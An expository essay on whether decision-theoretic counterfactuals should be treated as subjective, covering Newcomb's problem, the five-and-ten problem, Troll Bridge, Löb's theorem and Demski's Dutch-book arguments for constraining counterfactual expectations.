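# Do subjective counterfactuals abandon the original problem of decision theory?

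## The problem that counterfactuals were meant to solve

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Most versions of the theory rank the agent's options by how well things would go if the agent took them. The agent will take only one, so most of the ranking rests on claims about things that never happen. A *decision counterfactual* is a claim, used in choosing, about what would happen if the agent took a given option, whether or not it does. People make such claims all day without trouble. Someone who turns down a job has some idea of what the job would have been like, and without one it is hard to see how they had a reason to turn it down.

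Exact definitions are much harder to find. Since about 2010, a small group of researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, have looked for a formal account of decision counterfactuals that would still work when the agent's choice is the output of a fixed computation. They have not found one. Some decision theorists now think that no single right account exists, and that counterfactuals are subjective, learned, conventional, or relative to a standpoint. Critics answer that this moves the old problem without solving it.

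### One choice, three calculations

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to the literature in 1969, and it is still the standard case for showing how much depends on which counterfactuals an agent uses. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives a version in which a small box holds $1 and a big box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent may take the big box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor puts $10 in the big box if it foresees one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it foresees two-boxing.

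*Evidential decision theory* ranks options by conditional expectation, the value the agent expects on learning that it takes a given option. Since the predictor is perfect, the agent can infer that the big box is full if it learns that it one-boxes, and empty if it learns that it two-boxes. One-boxing is therefore worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, so the agent takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* ranks options by what they would bring about. The predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the big box. If the agent gives probability p to the big box being full, one-boxing is worth 10p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p. Two-boxing is worth $1 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. An agent that reasons like this is easy to predict, so the predictor leaves the big box empty and the agent gets $1.

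In *functional decision theory*, the newest of the three, the agent thinks of its choice as the output of a mathematical function that it computes and that the predictor, in modelling the agent, has in effect computed too (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). If the function returned "one-box", the agent would take one box and the predictor would have foreseen it, for a value of 10. If it returned "two-box", the agent would take both boxes and the predictor would have foreseen that, for a value of 1, so the agent takes one box.

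Yudkowsky and Soares put all three theories into one formula, adapted from Gibbard and Harper:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is how much the agent values o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The theories disagree only about what the hooked arrow means. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability. Causal decision theorists typically interpret it using a method that Judea Pearl made precise. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cut the arrows that run into the agent's act, set the act to a, and recompute only what lies downstream. Functional decision theorists do the same with the part of the graph that represents the output of the agent's decision function, rather than with the act.

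Evidential and functional decision theory give the same figures in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree in other cases. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke. Unlike the predictor, the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so a functional agent has no reason to think that it would be less likely to have the lesion if its output were different.

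None of this requires a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q, the conditional expectation is 10q for one-boxing and 1 + 10(1 − q) for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever q exceeds 0.55.

Demski uses "causal decision theory" broadly, for any theory that ranks options by counterfactuals, including functional decision theory. He calls the pair 10p and 1 + 10p the "physical" counterfactuals and the pair 10 and 1 the "logical" ones.

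### Choosing from inside the world

Each of these calculations assumes that the agent can suppose taking each of its options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to show when this assumption is safe. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Because he is outside the game, he can ask what any sequence of presses would produce. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she has no such function to give inputs to, and which action she takes is itself a fact about that environment.

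If Emmy is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, she will take exactly one action, and if she knows her own code she may be able to work out which. Her expectations conditional on any other action are then undefined. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 when A is an action she is certain not to take.

Because hardware can fail, an agent can assign every action at least a small probability, which avoids division by zero. But the resulting conditional expectations can still mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is malfunctioning, so it expects going right to turn out terribly. It therefore goes left for a reason unrelated to what lies along either path.

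Causal decision theory avoids the division by zero because it sets the act directly, but it is hard to say what exactly should be set. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no item labelled "the action". Someone has to choose a part of the machine to treat as a single node. Doing so discards information that may matter, for instance if some choices take so much computing that the machine overheats.

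Philosophers discuss a version of this problem that doesn't involve computers. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out two attractive ideas about what would have been true had you chosen differently: no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. These seem incompatible in a deterministic world, and many philosophers think that giving up either one causes problems for causal decision theory. Dmitri Gallow argues that one can keep both, but the post finds his argument unconvincing.

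### The five-and-ten problem

So far the agent has only lacked a sensible value for the options it will not take. The five-and-ten problem is worse, because the agent can prove that such an option has a definite but absurd value. Fallenstein wrote up a formal treatment, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, building on work by Vladimir Slepnev and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The version below is Demski and Garrabrant's.

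An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Two short programs describe the situation, and each has access to the other's code. The universe program pays 10 if the agent returns 10 and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent program spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns 5 the universe pays x, and if the agent returns 10 the universe pays y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

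If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it seems that the search must find nothing and the agent must take the $10. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 about formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the statement "if the agent returns 5 the universe pays 5, and if the agent returns 10 the universe pays 0".

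1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent, searching long enough, finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In formal logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning needs nothing but the code of the two programs, and the formal system can go through it too.
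6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's logic is valid. The statement "If the agent returns 10 the universe pays 0" is true because the agent does not return 10. The error is that the agent treated a true conditional of formal logic as a decision counterfactual. Anyone reading the universe program can see that the agent would have got $10 by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call what the agent found a "spurious proof". Further thought will not lead the agent to reject the proof, because acting on it makes the statement true.

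They concede that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An even-handed agent that looks for any proof about payoffs, shortest first, takes the $10 in this universe. But if we replace the universe program with one that provably behaves the same way but is harder to analyse, the legitimate proofs become long while the spurious ones stay short. Making the agent unsure of its situation doesn't help much either. If it is 95 per cent confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can apply within that 95 per cent.

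Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent forget that it wants as much money as possible and remember only that it follows some strategy of the form "take the $5 with probability p". Such a strategy earns an average of 10 − 5p dollars, so p = 0 is best and the agent takes the $10. This is the right answer, and it is easy to reach once an outside observer has chosen which fact the agent should forget, but a general method would need a rule for making that choice.

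People seem to manage without such a rule. Someone who knows they will take the $10 can still consider taking the $5. They may think something odd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still conclude that they would be $5 poorer, and they take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making involves something that nobody has yet written down.

### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

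The five-and-ten agent lacks a way to reason from the supposition "I return 10" when it can prove that it does not return 10. A *logical counterfactual* is a counterfactual whose supposition is provably false. Other names for it are "counterlogical" and "counterpossible".

Jessica Taylor wants to do without logical counterfactuals and has offered two alternatives, but she also explains why people come to want logical counterfactuals. A robot studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and learns that its source code is program A. It believes it is free to take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations it had when it chose, and the program returns X, as expected. But the robot remembers having a choice and wants to keep believing that it could have taken Y. If it could have, then there is a possible world with the same physics and the same code in which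 it takes Y. In that world, A returns Y on those observations. Yet a program's output on a given input is as fixed as a sum in arithmetic, so a world in which A returns Y is like one in which 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336.

An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the sun went out, the Earth would freeze", supposes something false but not contradictory, so one can describe a world where it happens. On the possible-worlds account that most philosophers use, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the closest worlds where its first half holds. If there are no worlds where the first half holds, the counterfactual is true whatever its second half is. So if there is no world where I take the $10, "if I took the $10 I would get $10" and "if I took the $10 I would get nothing" are both true, and an agent can't use them to choose.

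Functional decision theory depends directly on claims of this sort, because it ranks options by what would happen if a fixed function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such claims the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, though they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partial, because a mathematician wondering about an unproved conjecture is in doubt, while the five-and-ten agent has a proof.

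A better example for their side is in a companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They consider the claim that if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That claim seems sensible now, and they think it would still seem sensible after someone proved that P does not equal NP. So people appear to tell good logical counterfactuals from bad ones even after the premise has been proved false, though the example doesn't explain how.

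### What Soares and Fallenstein asked for

It is disputed whether later work on counterfactuals still has the aim that Soares and Fallenstein stated in 2015. They wrote that saying what a good decision is requires an exact definition of a process that starts from a description of the problem and "identifies the best available decision". Nobody could run this process, but it would serve as a definition, and having it would show that one understood the problem. Their motive was still practical, because they argued that without a formal account of good decisions, nobody can be very confident in a rule of thumb meant to produce them. Their paper is one of six that support MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda on advanced AI.

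The agent is supposed to go through the available actions, work out how much utility it would get from each, and return the best. This is harder than it looks because neither the set of available actions nor what would happen if the agent took them is defined. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the question of which actions are available. A theory of logical counterfactuals was meant to settle what would happen if the agent took each one. Given a description of the world, the agent's program, and the supposition that the program returns some action, the theory would determine what else would be different and what would stay the same. The agent could then treat its world as Alexei treats his game.

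They thought neither standard theory could do the job. Against evidential decision theory they offer a blackmail case. An agent that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He demands $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent one. An agent disposed to pay expects to lose about $100 million, and an agent disposed to refuse expects to lose $0.6 million.

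They object to causal decision theory because it recommends two-boxing or, in their own example, betraying an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. Many philosophers accept those recommendations and say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. These philosophers have less use for logical counterfactuals, since physical ones already give the answers they want, but they still need to explain what it means to set the action of a machine made of transistors.

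### Why no theory came of it

Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of defining logical counterfactuals precisely. Both belong to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which was a forerunner of functional decision theory.

One way is to extend Pearl's graphs, adding a node for each algorithm alongside the nodes for physical events. To evaluate an option, one changes the agent's algorithm node and lets the change spread through the graph. The difficulty is determining where it spreads. The method would have to detect that two machines run the same algorithm even when their programmers used different languages or disguised the code. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the reverse, and opponents that rely on a rough and partly mistaken model of the agent. No one had a general rule for how changing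 one logical fact affects another. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares's formula still took the graph as given, and they described finding the graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The other way uses proofs and needs no graph. The method goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks each action in turn to see whether ordinary arithmetic proves "if the agent's program returns this action, the world yields this outcome". It returns the first action for which this is provable. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there is no proof that either action yields 3, but there is a proof that cooperating yields 2, so the method picks cooperation.

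The method fails on simpler cases, such as a program that always returns Low in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med. Anything follows from a contradiction, so arithmetic also proves "if the program returns Med, the world yields 3". If the method happens to check Med before High, it outputs Med as the program's best option.

The error disappears when the program under evaluation is the proof-searching method itself, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014. A spurious proof that some action has the best outcome would lead the method to take that action, and then the action would not be one that it provably avoids. For the five-and-ten agent, by contrast, the spurious proof makes an action look bad, so the agent avoids the action and the proof stands. The proof-based method therefore gets its own case right because of the order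 in which it searches, but its error on the constant program shows that it doesn't capture what "would happen" means in general. It also fails where outcomes are random and no proof about them exists. Replacing proofs with probabilities conditional on the program's output brings back the division by zero.

These failures come from a more general problem. Given complete knowledge of the agent and the world, only one action is consistent with the facts, so Leong concludes that the question of what the agent should do has a trivial answer. To make the question nontrivial, we must suppose something inconsistent with the facts, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to block some of those inferences and keep others. Soares and Fallenstein ask exactly which laws of logic a program would violate if it returned something other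 than what it does return, and how that would affect other logical statements. They have no answer, and add that it "is not clear that these questions are meaningful".

If the idea of correct counterfactuals is not meaningful, one might stop looking for them and let each agent have its own. Demski and Garrabrant considered this in 2019 and granted that people who set up decision problems from the outside may be fooling themselves in thinking that correct counterfactuals exist. But they denied that calling counterfactuals subjective "dissolves" anything, because real-world agents somehow manage to pick the larger pile of money, and that still needs explaining.

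## The case for treating counterfactuals as subjective and learned

By 2021 Demski thought the problem "mostly settled". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he credits his change of mind to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, who argued that agents should rank their options by counterfactuals. Demski had resisted this for a long time because he could not see how anyone would know which counterfactuals were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think anyone needed to know. Eisenstat saw counterfactuals as just a more general framework, and thought the extra generality was needed to write down reasoning that people recognise as sound.

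The *subjective theory of counterfactuals* that grew out of this is modeled on probability theory. Under probability theory, someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 must give no rain a probability of 0.3. This and a few similar rules leave open how likely rain is, and people can still argue about the right *prior*, the beliefs with which a learner starts. But Demski thinks that anyone who had first tried to settle the objectively correct belief for every situation would have missed the rules. He proposes to treat counterfactuals the same way, by assuming that a very broad range of counterfactual beliefs can be rational and then looking for the few constraints that separate rational ones from irrational ones.

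Philosophers often defend the rules of probability with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that assigns a logical truth a probability below 1. If the probability is 0.9, the agent will sell for 90 cents a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The statement must be true, so the agent loses 10 cents. Demski uses the same kind of argument to work out how much freedom counterfactuals can have.

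### The permissive version

He starts with a theory that allows almost anything, which he calls "Permissive CDT" (for causal decision theory, in his broad sense). It has a basic conditional, C(A|B), which means roughly "if B happened, A would happen". Calling it basic means that it has no definition in terms of probabilities, proofs or causal graphs. It obeys one axiom:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

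An agent can test a counterfactual about its own action by taking that action. Suppose it believes that it would find $10 if it opened a box. If it opens the box and doesn't find $10, the belief was false.

The axiom rules out very little, because it applies only to the option the agent takes. An agent that takes the $5 bill may believe it would have got nothing by taking the $10 bill, and it can keep believing this as long as it never takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that two-boxes and finds the big box empty may believe it would have got nothing by one-boxing, or that it would have got $10. Demski allows further axioms in the permissive version, but only if they are weak enough that two-boxing can still be rational.

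Demski warns against requiring counterfactuals to follow many rules of ordinary logic, though he sees the appeal of requiring that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not-A|B) hold. The more such rules apply, the more likely it is that when a program provably returns 5, supposing "I return 10" will again lead to a contradiction.

Demski also leaves out two devices that other designs rely on. One is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will not take some action takes it. A consistent agent with this rule can never prove what it will do, which prevents the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. The other is forced exploration, where the agent picks an option at random some small fraction of the time to gather evidence about all of them. If one option is a button that destroys the world, such an agent will eventually press it. The button is an extreme example of a *trap*, an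 action that does irreversible harm. A permissive agent always takes the option that looks counterfactually best, counting the value of what it would learn, so it runs experiments when it thinks they are worth the risk. It is not guaranteed to learn as much as an agent that is forced to explore.

### The proof that the bridge will explode

The case for such a loose theory is that stricter theories fail on *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose results are also Eisenstat's. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

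In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms imply a contradiction. Hardly anyone believes it is inconsistent, so the bridge looks safe. This agent is also hard to mislead with spurious proofs, unlike the one in the five-and-ten problem.

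It still proves that crossing would be a disaster. As in the five-and-ten problem, the proof uses Löb's theorem, by which arithmetic can prove P if it can prove that P is true whenever P is provable. Here P is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays at least as much as staying. So arithmetic proves that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0.
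3. Arithmetic also proves P, according to which crossing pays −10. And it proves that the agent crosses, since one can check this by running the agent's program. So it proves that −10 equals 10 or 0, and it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the agent and the troll, and arithmetic can prove it.
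6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof. It can also prove that staying pays 0, so it stays.

The agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. It also reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Its decision to stay is not a mistake. An agent that acts only on proofs could never have shown that the bridge was safe, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

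In a second version, the agent acts on probabilities and still makes the wrong decision. It gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. It picks the option with the higher conditional expectation, unless it gives crossing probability zero, in which case it crosses (the chicken rule again). The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this exception. Now suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it could cross only because of the exception, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent therefore refuses to cross, however confident it was that its logic is sound, and even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

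Experience does not protect the agent. Demski considers an agent that learns by *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a market where simple programs called "traders" bet on them. He says, without writing out a proof of this claim, that such an agent might cross one bridge after another, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

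One reader defended the agent's refusal to cross, reasoning that if it crossed, it would have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski answers with an example from chess. A player considering a move has to work out where it leads without assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid the move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. The smoking lesion problem has a similar structure, with the lesion in place of the unsound logic.

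### Where the subjective view blocks the proof

Both versions of the proof assume that an agent which has proved that crossing yields −10 will not cross unless something is wrong with it. Defenders of the subjective view reject this assumption. The axiom ties counterfactuals to what happens when the agent acts, not to what the agent can prove. So an agent may prove P, "if I cross, I get −10", and still hold that it would get 10 if it crossed. If it then crosses because crossing looked best, that is not a dumb reason, and the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. This means the provability of P no longer implies P, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the agent never finds a proof of P.

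An agent could also escape by being careless about logic, such as by not quite believing what it has proved. Demski does not count this as a solution, because the agent would then make worse decisions if it became a better reasoner. He wants an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it proves and still crosses. He thinks it would be reasonable for an agent to refuse to cross because it seriously doubted that arithmetic is consistent. The original agent troubles him because it refuses whatever its prior.

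### A Dutch book against free counterfactuals

Despite this success, Demski thinks the permissive version is wrong. He argues that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual expectation for some option differs from its conditional expectation. His argument is general, but it is easier to follow with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the agent uses the physical counterfactuals and gives one-boxing a probability of 0.1. The predictor is perfect, so the agent also gives a probability of 0.1 to the big box being full. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is then 0.1 × $10 = $1, while its conditional expectation is $10.

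Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract for 20 cents. The contract pays whatever the agent finds in the big box, minus $1, if the agent one-boxes, and is void if it two-boxes. The agent is not yet choosing between boxes, so it treats its own choice as an uncertain event and bets according to its probabilities. It assigns probability 0.1 to one-boxing, in which case it will find $10 and the contract will pay $9. The contract is therefore worth 0.1 × $9 = 90 cents, and the agent buys it.

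While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent can now take one box or two, and sell the contract or keep it, and it ranks these four options by its counterfactuals. By those counterfactuals, if it one-boxed, it would find $1 on average, so the contract would pay nothing on average. If it two-boxed, the contract would be void. Selling looks 10 cents better in both cases, so the agent sells, and it has lost 10 cents whichever boxes it takes. An agent that used conditional expectations throughout would value the contract at $9 if it one-boxed, and would keep it.

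In general, let cdt(a) and edt(a) be the counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action a. The bookmaker's contract applies only if the agent does a, and it pays the difference between cdt(a) and what the agent actually gets, in whichever direction edt(a) favours the buyer. In advance the agent values it at

P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

The bookmaker sells it for some smaller amount 2d, buys it back for d, and keeps d.

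The bookmaker uses only numbers that the agent also has, so it is not cheating. The agent observes nothing new between the two trades, so it has not simply changed its mind. Even if it did learn something, it sells the contract whatever it decides, so it should have known in advance that it would not want the contract.

A more serious difficulty is the factor P(a). If the agent is certain that it will two-box, the contract is worth nothing to it and the bookmaker makes no money. The argument then shows only that the two expectations must agree about the action the agent actually takes, which is close to what the permissive axiom already requires. Demski concedes this but replies that realistic agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents that may not follow it. One critic answered that it matters where the uncertainty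 comes from. Suppose the agent always decides to two-box but occasionally one-boxes by accident. Then it never chooses between one-boxing with the contract and one-boxing without it. It sells the contract as part of a plan to two-box, under which the contract is worthless, and the contract had value only because of the accidents. Demski agrees that this agent does not fall for the Dutch book, but maintains that causal decision theory still advises it to.

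His earlier version of the argument, Demski (2019), *Dutch-Booking CDT*, is less general but avoids this difficulty, because it uses a problem in which a causal agent really is unsure what it will do. In "Death in Damascus", Death waits in the city where it has predicted the agent will be. The agent can stay or run. Whenever it leans towards one city, the other looks safer, so it ends up choosing each with probability one half and thinks it has an even chance of escape. When it chooses, it can also make a side bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if it survives. It takes the bet because it expects to gain half a unit. After acting, it realises that Death will have predicted its choice, so it accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 would cancel out, so the agent loses half a unit whether or not it survives.

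A commenter objected that the side bets might change which option is best, and so change the conditional expectations that the bookmaker exploits. Demski answers this by keeping the bets too small to affect the choice. In his reworked example, the agent loses only nine-tenths of a millionth of a unit, but this is still a Dutch book.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion about ordinary causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). They describe a single choice in which a causal agent willingly takes an option that loses money on average, then extend it to a series of choices in which the loss is certain. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive version, also came to accept Demski's argument. It is less clear how much weight a Dutch book should carry. In the discussion of Demski's 2021 post, a critic asked why an agent should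 care that it could be exploited through trades that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski granted that this was a weakness, but said that Dutch books have a good record of leading to principles that people find attractive for other reasons.

### Equal in practice but not by definition

Demski needs counterfactual expectations that match conditional expectations in real situations, where a bookmaker could exploit a difference, but that can differ from them inside the hypothetical reasoning of the Troll Bridge proof. The two can't simply be the same thing, because the agents that refuse to cross Troll Bridge already treat them that way. Those agents work out what would happen if they took an action by adding the action to what they know and seeing what follows, an approach Demski calls the "inferential theory".

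He calls this version "restrictive counterfactual decision theory". It keeps the basic conditional and adds constraints on it. These should be strong enough that an agent's learned counterfactual expectations eventually approach its learned conditional expectations, at least where it gets good feedback. They should not force the two to be equal at every moment, and they must not let a proof that crossing is bad determine the counterfactual.

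Troll Bridge shows how this could work. Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and both 0 for staying, so a bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Under the supposition that the agent has proved "if I cross, I get −10", its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent then still crosses, the bridge holds, and the agent gets 10. The proof therefore fails, and the agent's actual conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical situation that never arises. Demski considers a revised troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two differ, but he thinks this troll would merely be punishing everyone who does not reason evidentially.

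In this example the two expectations agree by stipulation, and a real theory would have to explain why they agree. Demski conjectures that the agreement comes from curiosity. If an agent is confident that there are no traps and cares enough about the future, a gap between its two expectations for an option is a reason to try the option and see which is right, so it will keep trying the option until the gap closes. If the agent fears a trap or cares little about the future, the gap may never close, but then the agent also has little evidence for its conditional expectation. One could skip the learning by making the two expectations equal in the prior, but Demski worries that this would bring back the Troll Bridge proof. The permissive axiom is not enough to make the expectations converge, because it seems to let an agent in a repeated Newcomb's problem keep its physical counterfactuals forever.

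Demski suggests getting what is missing either by finding more axioms or by replacing counterfactuals with a new kind of conditional bet. A bet on A conditional on B pays out if both happen, and the bookmaker refunds it if B does not happen. Such a bet is normally built out of ordinary bets on combinations of A and B, which gives the usual formula for conditional probability. Once the agent proves that B implies A, the formula forces the conditional probability of A to be 1, and the agent fails Troll Bridge again. Demski would treat the conditional bet as basic, so that a proof need not fix its price. Some philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because it fails when P(B) is zero. As far as Demski knows, they still accept it whenever P(B) is positive, so his proposal is more radical. It would probably need the chicken rule as well, but he thinks the Troll Bridge proof would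 still fail, since the agent could cross simply because the bets favoured crossing.

### What Demski leaves unproved

Demski wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". Nobody had worked out which further axioms are compatible with crossing Troll Bridge and which bring the failure back, and nobody had proved that either version learns well. Demski expected a proof for the permissive version to assume that there are no traps, that the agent gets enough feedback about its utility, and probably that it never meets problems like Newcomb's. He hoped to drop the last assumption for the restricted version. He strongly suspected, but had not shown, that a permissive agent that might meet Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite its own decision procedure, and that a restricted agent would not.

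He did not know how his proposal would handle the kind of blackmail Soares and Fallenstein describe. He grouped it with other cases that he expected to require updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have committed to in advance. Still, he thought that if the mathematics worked out, his proposal might be all there is to know about counterfactuals for the purposes of decision theory.

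### Work since 2021

Demski's later work has mostly gone in other directions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of learning to choose that doesn't use counterfactuals. The agent faces an endless series of choices and sees the reward only for the option it takes. The theory leaves the rewards for the other options undefined. Instead, the agent has a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward. To be rational, the agent must not, on average, expect more than it gets in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing it by following its recommendations from time to time, and the rewards from those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

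They illustrate this with a choice between a safe option that pays ½ and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it would pick and also that the other was better, which is a contradiction. The learning agent avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the safe option and expect ½" always proves accurate, so the agent learns to get at least ½ on average, and nobody has to decide whether it would have got 1 by taking the risky option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of this kind avoid Dutch books in the limit. But these agents must keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher payoff, which is close to the forced exploration that Demski wanted to avoid because of traps.

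*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent would be content to keep its own decision procedure, and sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, updateless agents would not strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents have no basic counterfactual. They choose by conditional expectation, calculated from the prior, and they avoid conditioning on a contradiction because they do not know their own choices in advance. In the most developed result, the agent knows what rule it follows but not which actions the rule will pick. The paper offers only conjectures about agents with limited computing power. Demski's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited May 2026) discusses letting updateless agents change some of their probabilities without fully updating on evidence. None of this work supplies the constraints that the restricted version needs.

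Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* also bears on the Dutch book. He treats a decision problem as a test of a decision procedure, and argues that it is unfair to fault the procedure for its choices if the beliefs it is given do not match what happens when it runs. One way to make this precise is to require an agent to give probability zero to any action it will not choose. An agent that always two-boxes would then be certain that it will two-box, and the bookmaker could not make money from it. The bookmaker could still profit in Death in Damascus if the agent really picks each city half the time. Demski would relax the requirement only in exchange for guarantees about what agents learn over time, and he has not proved any for the restricted version.

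## The case for treating counterfactuals as conventions or as relative to a standpoint

Demski relies on learning to keep an agent's counterfactuals in line with what happens. Other writers also deny that there is a single correct set of counterfactuals, but without using a theory of learning. Some think conventions of language settle what a counterfactual claim means. Others think an action counts as an option, or an event as a cause, only from some standpoint.

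### What the wording of a problem decides

Leong, who proposed that the five-and-ten agent forget part of what it knows, thinks there is only one world and that people construct counterfactuals as tools for thinking about it. In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019), he discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the agent can see $10 in the big box and knows that the predictor is perfect. To work out what it would get by taking both boxes, the agent has to drop one of these facts, because they can't both be true if it takes both boxes. If it drops the predictor's accuracy, the $10 would still be there and it would get $11. If it drops the $10, the big box would have been empty and it would get $1.

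Leong thinks readers use a problem's wording to infer what holds in counterfactual worlds. "Omega is a perfect predictor" (Omega being the usual name for the predictor) seems to apply whatever the agent chooses. If the agent instead learns from an infallible source that Omega will predict its choice correctly, this may apply only to its actual choice. Similarly, saying that a box "always" contains some money seems to cover counterfactual worlds, while saying that it contains the money may not. People also tend to hold the rules of a game fixed, because decision problems are normally about winning within the rules.

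This counts against Leong's own earlier proposal. A general method of choosing what the agent should forget may be unnecessary, since the problem statement may already show which of its claims hold in every counterfactual world. If it doesn't, the problem is ambiguous and needs to be stated more clearly.

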